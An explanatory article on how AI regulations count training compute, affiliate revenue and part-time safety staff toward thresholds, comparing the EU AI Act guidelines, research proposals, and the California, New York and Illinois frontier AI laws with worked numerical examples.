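# Counting shared compute and part-time safety staff toward regulatory thresholds

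## How a rule counts a resource

Many laws and company policies depend on an amount of something. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives two examples from outside AI: a US business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces closer supervision. In AI law the amount is usually computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other rules require a certain amount, such as the number of operators a nuclear plant must keep on shift. Applying any of these rules requires counting, which gets difficult when several users share the resource.

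Suppose an AI developer trains one large base model and builds three products on it: a coding assistant, a tutor and a customer-service agent. Each product also gets some further training of its own. If a law sets duties by the amount of computation used to create each product, does the base model's computation count in full toward all three, get divided among them, or not count at all? Suppose the company has also promised to employ a certain number of safety researchers, and one researcher spends half her week on safety and the other half on one of the products. Does she count as one safety researcher, half of one, or none?

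The counting rule is the part of a law or policy that settles such questions. A complete one answers five:

- Which unit does it use?
- Whose resource counts?
- Over what period?
- How does it credit shared use?
- Who checks the result?

Where the text is silent on one of these, the party that does the counting usually gets to pick the answer.

### Units, owners and periods

The usual unit for AI models is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations needed to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one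 Nvidia A100, an AI processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU figure in a week would take about 53,000 A100s.

Nobody tallies operations one at a time. For language models the standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numeric values that a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training procedure works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token costs 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10^12 operations. Over roughly 15.6 trillion tokens that comes to 3.8 × 10^25,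 the figure for its main training run in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Some models route each token through only a part of their parameters, and for those N covers only the active ones.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent for large models. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods in 23 cases and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4, which is enough to decide whether a rule applies. If the formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 for a model and the hardware method gives 1.19 × 10^25, the first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is above it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and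 that regulators use an average, but they recommend the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. In this example, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^25, which is below it.

A rule can count staff by headcount or by full-time equivalents (FTEs). Headcount is the number of people employed, whatever their hours. The FTE count is the total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job, so two half-time workers count as one. A firm with seven full-time and six half-time employees has a headcount of 13 and an FTE count of 10. An exemption for firms with at most ten employees would cover this firm if the rule counted FTEs, but not if it counted headcount.

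Aggregation means adding together the resources of related companies, sites or accounts before comparing the total with a threshold. Two companies are affiliates when one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Three affiliates with 40 employees each are below a limit of 100 when counted separately, but aggregation gives the group 120 employees and puts it over the limit. Without aggregation, firms have an incentive to split up to stay below the threshold. But aggregation can make a rule cover too many firms. *The California Report* warns that measures of company size may include huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI, because such measures do not separate a company's AI work from everything else it does.

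The counting period matters most where numbers fluctuate. A seasonal business with 60 workers for half the year and 30 for the other half is over a limit of 50 on any day in its busy season but under it on the yearly average. Training compute builds up over a whole project, so the question is which stages count as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run on bulk data, and leave out fine-tuning, the shorter training that later adapts the model. Their reasons were partly practical. Developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the extra compute was usually around 1 percent of pre-training, and at most about 14 percent for any large model they knew of. That argument was weaker a year later, when Erben and colleagues could point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer had used about a fifth of its compute budget on the stages after pre-training.

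Mostly, nobody checks the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares existing compute rules and finds that all of them rely on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies could in principle provide an outside check, since they already bill customers by the chip-hour and could convert those bills into a rough operation count. *The California Report* cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if a company alone decides whether the rule covers it.

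### Three ways to credit what is shared

Return to the three products, now with numbers. The base model took 9 × 10^24 operations, and each product added 2 × 10^24 of its own, so the developer performed 15 × 10^24 in all. Imagine a rule that places duties on every product with more than 10^25 operations behind it. (The rule is made up; only the number comes from the EU.)

Full attribution credits the whole of a shared resource to each user. Proportional attribution credits a share of it, here one third. Zero attribution credits none of it.

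| Attribution of the base model | Each product | Sum of the three | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11 × 10^24 | 33 × 10^24 | All three |
| Proportional | 5 × 10^24 | 15 × 10^24 | None |
| Zero | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | None |

Full attribution counts the base model's computation three times, so the sum is more than double what the developer actually used. This does no harm when a regulator looks at one product at a time, but it misleads anyone who adds up the entries to learn how much computation a company or a country uses. Zero attribution undercounts instead. It omits the base model's 9 × 10^24 operations, 60 percent of the total, unless the rule also counts the base model as a separate model.

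Only the proportional figures add up to the true total, but the rule still needs a basis for dividing the shared compute. Equal shares are simple but easy to dilute. If the developer launches six more small products on the same base, each product's share falls to 1 × 10^24 and its count to 3 × 10^24, although no product has become less capable. Shares based on usage or revenue would shift from month to month. Shares based on how much the common part contributes to each product's abilities would be the most sensible, but nobody knows how to calculate them. Erben and colleagues studied the related problem of models that help to train other models and found no reliable way to convert a gain in capability into an amount of compute.

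Dilution causes trouble because computation and labour differ. A finished base model is non-rival, in economists' terms, because one product's use of it takes nothing away from another's. Attributing all of its computation to each of the three products therefore describes each one fairly well, even though adding the three figures gives the wrong total. A researcher, by contrast, can spend a given hour on only one job. If the safety team and the product team each list her as a full member, both entries overstate what she does for that team, and her actual hours are the better measure. The right measure for staff depends on the rule's purpose, however. If the rule is meant to ensure that someone can be reached in an emergency, an employee with a second job may serve as well as one without, provided that she is never needed in both jobs at the same moment.

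### Triggers and minimums

Whether a regulated party gains by counting more or less of a resource depends on the kind of rule. A trigger threshold is an amount above which duties begin, so the party gains by counting less. When the rule is a minimum requirement, an amount the party must provide, the party gains by counting more.

Suppose the company with the half-time researcher has promised to employ eleven people on safety. Eight of its staff work only on safety, and four, including her, split their week evenly between safety and product work. With full attribution, the company has twelve safety staff and keeps its promise. It falls short with proportional attribution, which gives ten, and with zero attribution, which gives eight. Full attribution is therefore the lenient method here, although it was the strict one for the three products, where it was the only method that brought them under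 the law. The difference arises because a party wants to stay below the law's threshold but reach the number it promised.

The other parts of a counting rule also have opposite effects under a trigger and a minimum. Aggregation makes a trigger stricter, because it stops a firm from avoiding the threshold by splitting into pieces that are each too small to reach it. It can make a minimum laxer, because three sites could pool their staff to meet a quota that none of them meets alone. Headcount is higher than FTE wherever people work part-time, so using it makes a trigger stricter and a minimum easier to meet. A legislator who copies a definition of "employee" from an existing statute should therefore first check whether it was written for a trigger or a minimum.

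Companies also evade the two kinds of rule differently. Under a trigger, they are tempted to underreport resources. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* expects that some companies will find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and mentions proposals to monitor usage just below the threshold for signs that a developer has split up a project or sent part of it elsewhere. Under a minimum, companies are tempted to overreport resources, and the cheapest way to do that is to give existing employees a second title. An auditor would look for unreported computing work under a trigger, and would check under a minimum whether staff actually work the hours claimed for them.

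### Why count resources at all

AI regulators want to find dangerous models or make sure that someone competent is paying attention, and they count resources as a convenient substitute for both. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still drawing up a budget, whereas test results exist only after there is a model to test, and effects on society come later still. If a law requires precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, only a measure available that early can trigger them. Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also roughly tracks spending, so a high threshold spares university groups and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the chip costs of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic. In comments of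 April 2025, LawAI, a legal research group, preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the size of the developer.

The drawback of a count is that it stands in for risk without measuring it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, explain that compute correlates with a model's error rate in training, the error rate with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All three correlations are loose, and they call the result a "very crude proxy". According to research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites, better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing training-compute thresholds do not address the computation a model uses after training, when it answers requests,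 although developers can now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into those who support compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies, and those who accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk. The defenders' best reply is that a threshold need only be a first filter. A model over the threshold gets a closer look, and little is lost if it proves harmless. *The California Report* takes a similar position, that compute may serve as a cheap first screening but should never be used alone.

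That answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, but it does much less about dangerous models below it, which are never examined closely unless the law provides another reason to review them. Researchers once used MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to search for toxic ones, and within six hours it had proposed tens of thousands. Specialised models like this can need far less computation than a frontier language model.

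Counts of people have the same weakness. *The California Report* advises against general company-size thresholds in AI because some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, may be relatively small by headcount. A staffing minimum measures whether staff are present, which doesn't guarantee good care. A roster can show that four qualified people were on duty last night, but an inspector has to find out in another way whether any of them was tired, badly trained or busy with the other half of a double job.

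## The EU AI Act: compute shared between models

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which applies to "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a general-purpose model (one that can competently do many different tasks). The word "cumulative" is difficult to apply when a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, starts from parameters that another company published, or merges several older models into one. The article does not specify which of the operations used to produce that text, those parameters or those older models count toward the new model's total.

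The provider, the Act's term for whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission considers this. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if the model is below the threshold.

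### What the Commission counts

The Act explains how to count compute in one sentence, in recital 111 of its preamble. The total includes compute used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn that sentence into a counting rule. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

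As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data, this means the computation of the model that generated it, including the part of its output that the developer threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. If the developer merges several models, or starts from existing parameters instead of random ones, the compute that went into those parameters counts too. The provider may leave out the compute for:

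- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and simulated attacks;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what the staff learn from them;
- training a "teacher" model from which another model learns (a technique called distillation);
- training helper models, such as reward models, which score answers during training;
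- repeating calculations to save memory.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other material on the web. However, a developer appears to be able to exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic dataset by publishing it, even though publication doesn't change how much the model learns from the data. The exemption for teacher models could matter even more, because training a teacher may take far more compute than training its student.

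The counting period starts with the large pre-training run and covers everything the same provider later does to the model, even after release. This goes further than the recital, which mentions only work before deployment. A model released at 9 × 10^24 can therefore cross the threshold a year later through updates. The Commission would also treat the coding assistant, the tutor and the customer-service agent from the previous section as one model, since one company developed all three from the same base. The guidelines do not settle whether parallel branches add up. The total is 15 × 10^24 if they do and 11 × 10^24 if each branch is counted only with the base, and both exceed 10^25.

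A second, lower threshold indicates whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's threshold is more than 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the draft set the figure at 10^22. The Commission raised it because the smallest models on which it had based the draft came from universities and non-profits. In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models at the new level and another 126 that might reach it, according to the technology news site The Stack. The number is only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations.

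The two thresholds use different definitions of training compute. The provider counts everything described above toward the 10^25 threshold, but only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters toward the 10^23 indicator, which leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data. A model trained with 8 × 10^22 operations, plus 3 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data, therefore stays below the 10^23 indicator. If both numbers were 100 times larger, the model would exceed the 10^25 threshold, because the total would be 1.1 × 10^25.

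Providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as they believe the true figure is within 30 percent of the one they report. A provider that honestly reports 9.9 × 10^24 may therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. The margin is only for uncertainty, so providers can't subtract 30 percent from a total they know, and they have to document their assumptions. But a provider with one estimate above the threshold and one below it can choose the method that gives the lower figure. The averaging that Erben and colleagues proposed would have removed that choice.

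### Joint projects and modified models

If several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. A company that commissions a model from another company and puts it on the market is the provider. The threshold applies to the model, so partners cannot stay below it by dividing the compute among themselves.

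A different rule applies when an outside company trains a finished model further. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a ratio because compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a third of the compute corresponds to roughly a third as much data for a model of any size. A company over the limit has to document only its own modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the company takes on the full set of duties.

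The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large at present. Llama 3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.27 × 10^25. An outside company could therefore use more compute to modify that model than the systemic-risk threshold and still not become a provider under the indicator.

Often the modifier does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 10^25 if the original is in the systemic-risk class and 10^23 otherwise.

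| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Not knowing the original model's training compute cuts the modifier's limit to about a quarter in the first row and about a ninetieth in the second. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, and a developer who keeps it secret lowers the limit for every company that builds on the model.

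The guidelines do not cover a chain of modifiers. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, below the systemic-risk threshold, and publishes it. Companies B, C and D, which are unrelated to each other, then train it further in turn.

| Company | Adds | As share of A's compute | As share of the model it received | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 32% | 11.9 × 10^24 |
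| C | 2.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 24% | 14.8 × 10^24 |
| D | 2.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 20% | 17.7 × 10^24 |

None of the three changes uses more than a third of the original model's compute, whether "the original model" means A's or the one that each company received. But the model passes 10^25 at the first step and ends with almost twice A's compute. A is not responsible for changes made by unrelated companies, and B, C and D are not providers. Going by the indicator alone, no company has the systemic-risk duties. A single company making all three changes would have added 97 percent of A's compute and become the provider. If each company may measure against the model it received, the companies could add even more compute without becoming providers, because the one-third limit then grows at every step. Three companies could multiply A's compute by almost (4/3)^3, or about 2.4.

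A small difference in added compute would also have taken B from no duties to the full set. If B had added 3.1 × 10^24 instead of 2.9 × 10^24, it would have been a provider, and its model's total would have been 12.1 × 10^24, because the compute behind existing parameters counts.

The Commission has two ways to deal with such a chain. The one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could find such a change even below that figure. And if B, C and D were acting on A's behalf, their work would count as A's. Erben and colleagues suggest a simpler test for training that passes between companies, under which notification is due once it is reasonably certain that the original compute and the additions together will exceed the threshold. This test would require B to notify, but it would also require D to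 know how much compute A, B and C had each used, and companies seldom publish such figures.

### Counting what shapes the parameters

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre uses a narrower general rule than the guidelines. In doubtful cases, they would count computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are made for that particular model and depend on its current state.

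AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, more than 500 times fewer. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss nearly all of this compute. The search counts under the second question because the positions it produced reflected how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

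Most synthetic data fails both tests. A developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it, so Erben and colleagues treat it like a dataset written by humans and leave out the compute used to make it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They also doubt that anyone could measure this compute consistently, since one developer may keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred. The Commission's answer is to count every sample generated, which is workable for a company that makes its own data but much harder for one that buys data from a supplier that won't disclose its methods.

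Helper models are more complicated, and the study works through a real case, the language model Tülu 405B from the research institute AllenAI. After its main training, the model went through a stage in which it learned from pairs of answers, one more useful than the other. The stage had six steps:

1. The developers assembled a set of prompts.
2. A pool of outside models answered them, and so did Tülu itself in its current state (the "reference model").
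3. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers.
4. The developers paired useful answers with less useful ones.
5. The reference model calculated how probable it found each answer.
6. The developers trained Tülu on the pairs, comparing its new probabilities with the stored ones.

Step 6 counts because it updates the parameters. Step 5 doesn't update them, but it counts under the second question because its probabilities are useless for training any other model. Everything in steps 1 to 4 is reusable, so it doesn't count, and neither does the compute used to train the outside models and the grader.

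Little compute remains. Running the reference model adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six for training, so 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens require 8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6), or roughly 5 × 10^20 operations. The original training took about 4 × 10^25, some 80,000 times more. The stage raised the model's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues conclude that a stage that adds very little to the count can still improve particular abilities a great deal, possibly including dangerous ones. They would therefore let the regulator demand figures for any technique, however little compute it uses.

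To spare developers effort, the study would otherwise not require detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of total compute. It bases this figure on measurement error, since smaller amounts would be indistinguishable from that error. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean is a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, from each. The study rounds this 18 percent up to 20 percent.

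The study is ambiguous about whether a developer may use this allowance to get under the 10^25 threshold. In one place, providers only certify that the items they haven't listed stay under 20 percent, which suggests that those items remain in the total. In another, small techniques count if the regulator asks for them, which suggests that otherwise they don't. If developers may leave these items out, any run below 1.25 × 10^25 operations could fall under the threshold. For example, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 would come to 0.96 × 10^25 without a fifth of its operations.

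Averaging two estimates makes this harder. The hardware estimate normally includes everything the chips did, so it would still be 1.2 × 10^25 even if the developer lowered the formula estimate to 0.96 × 10^25 by leaving out the small items. The geometric mean of the two is 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. To get below it, the developer would have to omit the same operations from both estimates. A regulator could close the gap completely by dividing the declared figure by 0.8 before comparing it with the threshold. The Commission avoided the problem by leaving the allowance out of its guidelines, although its 30 percent error margin creates a similar range of uncertainty.

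### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) assumes that developers will try to game any rule they face. It proposes counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, including preparing data, training a teacher model, evaluating intermediate versions, and training five candidate models to keep the best. It exempts work that serves only to reduce risks to society.

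Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer put its direct development cost at less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, much of the model's ability came from distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose cost the developer neither included nor published. Leaving out the stronger model can lower a count of operations in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^25 operations and then a student with 3 × 10^24. The Commission would exclude the teacher's training from the student's count. Casper and colleagues would include it, which brings the student to at least 2.3 × 10^25. The teacher is itself over the threshold, but the obligations apply to it only if it reaches the market. An internal model can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, so a teacher might qualify.

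The proposal is more lenient about open resources. A developer that downloads another party's free model or dataset would not count the compute behind it, partly because the figures are often impossible to find and partly because everyone else has the same resource. This exemption alone would let a developer publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart the count at zero. Regulators would therefore count the compute behind anything the developer itself had released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, so that they could not pass a model around among themselves. A developer could still wait seven months, but the field moves so fast that the delay would put it at a disadvantage.

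The Commission is usually less strict than Casper and colleagues, but it is stricter on open models. Suppose a start-up takes another company's open model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 4 × 10^24. Because the addition is more than a third of the original compute, the Commission treats the start-up as a provider and includes the compute behind the existing parameters, for a total of 13 × 10^24. Under Casper and colleagues' exemption, only the added 4 × 10^24 counts.

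The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, published the narrowest method in a short 2024 guide to measuring compute. Casper and colleagues say the Forum counts only the end-to-end training of the model, leaves out repeated calculations and discarded branches, and lets the calculation vary with the context. They object that developers could then move much of the work into activities that don't count. Erben and colleagues built their own guidance on the Forum's and largely agree with its technical points.

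A company's research usually contributes to several projects, and Casper and colleagues admit that nobody can assign all of it cleanly to one model. They propose an itemised report in which the developer justifies every estimate and exemption, much as companies do in financial accounts. An auditor could then at least see what the developer counted and what it left out. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data, which takes none but costs more.

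### One dataset, three models

Suppose a developer generates a synthetic dataset with 3 × 10^24 operations and uses it to train three models, each of which takes another 8 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. Full attribution of the dataset gives each model 1.1 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold. Proportional attribution gives 9 × 10^24 and zero attribution gives 8 × 10^24, both below the threshold.

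| Counting scheme | Attribution of the dataset | Each model | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private dataset | Full | 11 × 10^24 | Yes |
| European Commission, public dataset | Zero | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Zero | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own private dataset | Full | 11 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, someone else's free dataset | Zero | 8 × 10^24 | No |
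| Frontier Model Forum | Zero | 8 × 10^24 | No |

Nobody proposes proportional attribution, which makes sense because a dataset, like a base model, is non-rival. With full attribution, the three counts add up to 33 × 10^24 operations, although the developer performed only 27 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues mention that a regulator could look at a family of related models as a whole instead of at each model separately. The developer would then report 27 × 10^24 operations once, without having to attribute them to individual models.

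The dataset accounts for 27 percent of the larger total, which is less than the Commission's 30 percent error margin. A developer that counted the dataset in full, as the Commission's rule requires, and estimated 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith would still be within the permitted error if the true figure were 11 × 10^24. Near the threshold, the quality of the estimate can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

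### Does a broad count punish merging?

Erben and colleagues warn that counting all compute discourages useful techniques, such as merging. When a developer merges two models that it trained independently, their compute adds up, but the capabilities do not rise in proportion. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but their merger, at 12 × 10^24 FLOP, is above it, even if it performs only slightly better than either.

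Reuse in general has the same problem. Suppose a company has an old model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and could improve it with another 1.5 × 10^24. The total would be 10.5 × 10^24, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Training a new model from scratch with 9.5 × 10^24 would keep the company under the threshold but use more than six times as much new compute.

Erben and colleagues propose two corrections. The first is to count a shared base only once when models are merged. Three specialised versions of a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model, each with 1 × 10^24 of extra training, would come to 9 × 10^24 after merging, whereas counting the base three times would give 21 × 10^24. The second is to count only the largest part when a developer joins models as separate parts of a larger one. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 each would then count as 9 × 10^24, whereas adding them up, as the Commission's wording seems to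 require, gives 9 × 10^25. The researchers concede that developers could hide compute this way, but they have seen no evidence that anyone does and would change the rule if it happened.

The reply, following Casper and colleagues' reasoning, is that developers will shift their work into any compute that isn't counted. The Act also lets the provider of an unimpressive merged model use test results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties apply in the meantime.

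Counting a shared base once seems right on either view, since the developer performed those operations only once. The largest-part rule is harder to defend because it could understate a project's compute tenfold and would invite abuse. The lack of evidence for such abuse means little, since the rule does not yet exist.

### Enforcement and review in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

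The compute figures that developers declare will be difficult to check. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who reveal that figures are false. Cloud companies' records would be a more direct check, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' help to get the records.

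Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they expected the current one to cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how uncertain the number was. Raising the threshold would settle the dispute over the three models in the example, but the same dispute would arise over models trained with ten times as much compute.

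An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The counting rules also seem to be unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose AI from 18 July 2026, but the existing guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, so the year is probably an error.

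## US frontier AI laws: adding up affiliates, revenue and spending

The EU's threshold depends on the model, while US laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) also depend on the size of the company behind it. A developer first counts the operations used to train a model to find out whether the law applies. It then adds its affiliates' revenue to its own to determine how many duties it has.

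### California's two thresholds

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". When one company does all the training, this amounts to full attribution of a shared base. If the coding assistant, tutor and customer-service agent from the first section used ten times as much compute, the base model would take 9 × 10^25 operations and each product would add 2 × 10^25. Each product would then total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model.

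SB 53 lists what the count must include but has no list of exclusions like the European Commission's. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed experiments. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data is over the threshold only if the second amount counts.

California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Because intended compute counts, the duties can start before the run reaches 10^26 operations. But the wording also seems to count only the compute used by a single person. Suppose company A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but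 neither company used that much itself, so on this reading it would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. B could still be a frontier developer if its count includes A's original training run, which the definition of a frontier model arguably allows.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's nearly identical definition as excluding companies that only use, license or host other developers' models or build applications on them. Under that reading, B would be exempt if it had only built an app, but it is less clear whether a company that adds a fifth of the compute would be.

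Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under that clause.

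Under SB 53, a developer is large if it and its affiliates "collectively" had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers first set the figure at $100 million, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said was meant to protect small start-ups. The committee's later *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Another change removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

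### Who counts as an affiliate

SB 53 defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. If a holding company owns both an AI lab with $50 million in revenue and a supermarket chain with $2 billion, their combined revenue of $2.05 billion makes the lab a large frontier developer.

SB 53 counts either all of an affiliate's revenue or none of it, so a great deal depends on the meaning of "control", which its definitions don't explain. The simplest test is ownership of more than half the votes. US securities regulations, which define affiliates in almost the same words, use a broader one, the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or other means. A California court might adopt that test, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

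The two tests can give different answers for a 40 percent shareholder. If the founders hold the other 60 percent and vote together, the shareholder can't outvote them. But if thousands of small investors own the rest and few of them vote, 40 percent is usually enough to choose the board. Contracts also complicate this, because an investor with no votes might supply all of a lab's chips and have the right to veto its budget.

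The text also leaves open how to add the revenues. Suppose a lab earns $300 million from customers and pays $250 million of it to its own subsidiary for computing services. Added together, the two companies' gross revenues are $550 million. Consolidated accounts would leave out the payment within the group and show $300 million. SB 53 refers to the revenues the companies "collectively" had, which could mean either total, and only the $550 million total exceeds the threshold.

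Acquisitions raise a similar question. Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue buys a small lab in March 2027. The revenue that counts is from 2026, when the two weren't yet affiliates. The lab could become large in March 2027 if a court looks at its current affiliates, or only in January 2028 if the court looks at its affiliates during the year whose revenue counts.

### New York and Illinois

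New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same revenue test.

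All three states therefore add up the same revenues over the same year and compare the total with the same $500 million threshold. They also define "affiliate" in the same words, and neither New York nor Illinois defines "control". The laws differ in how they treat parties other than a single company that trains and keeps its own model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | "Person" not defined | Counts as a person | Counts as a person |
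| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research | No exemption |
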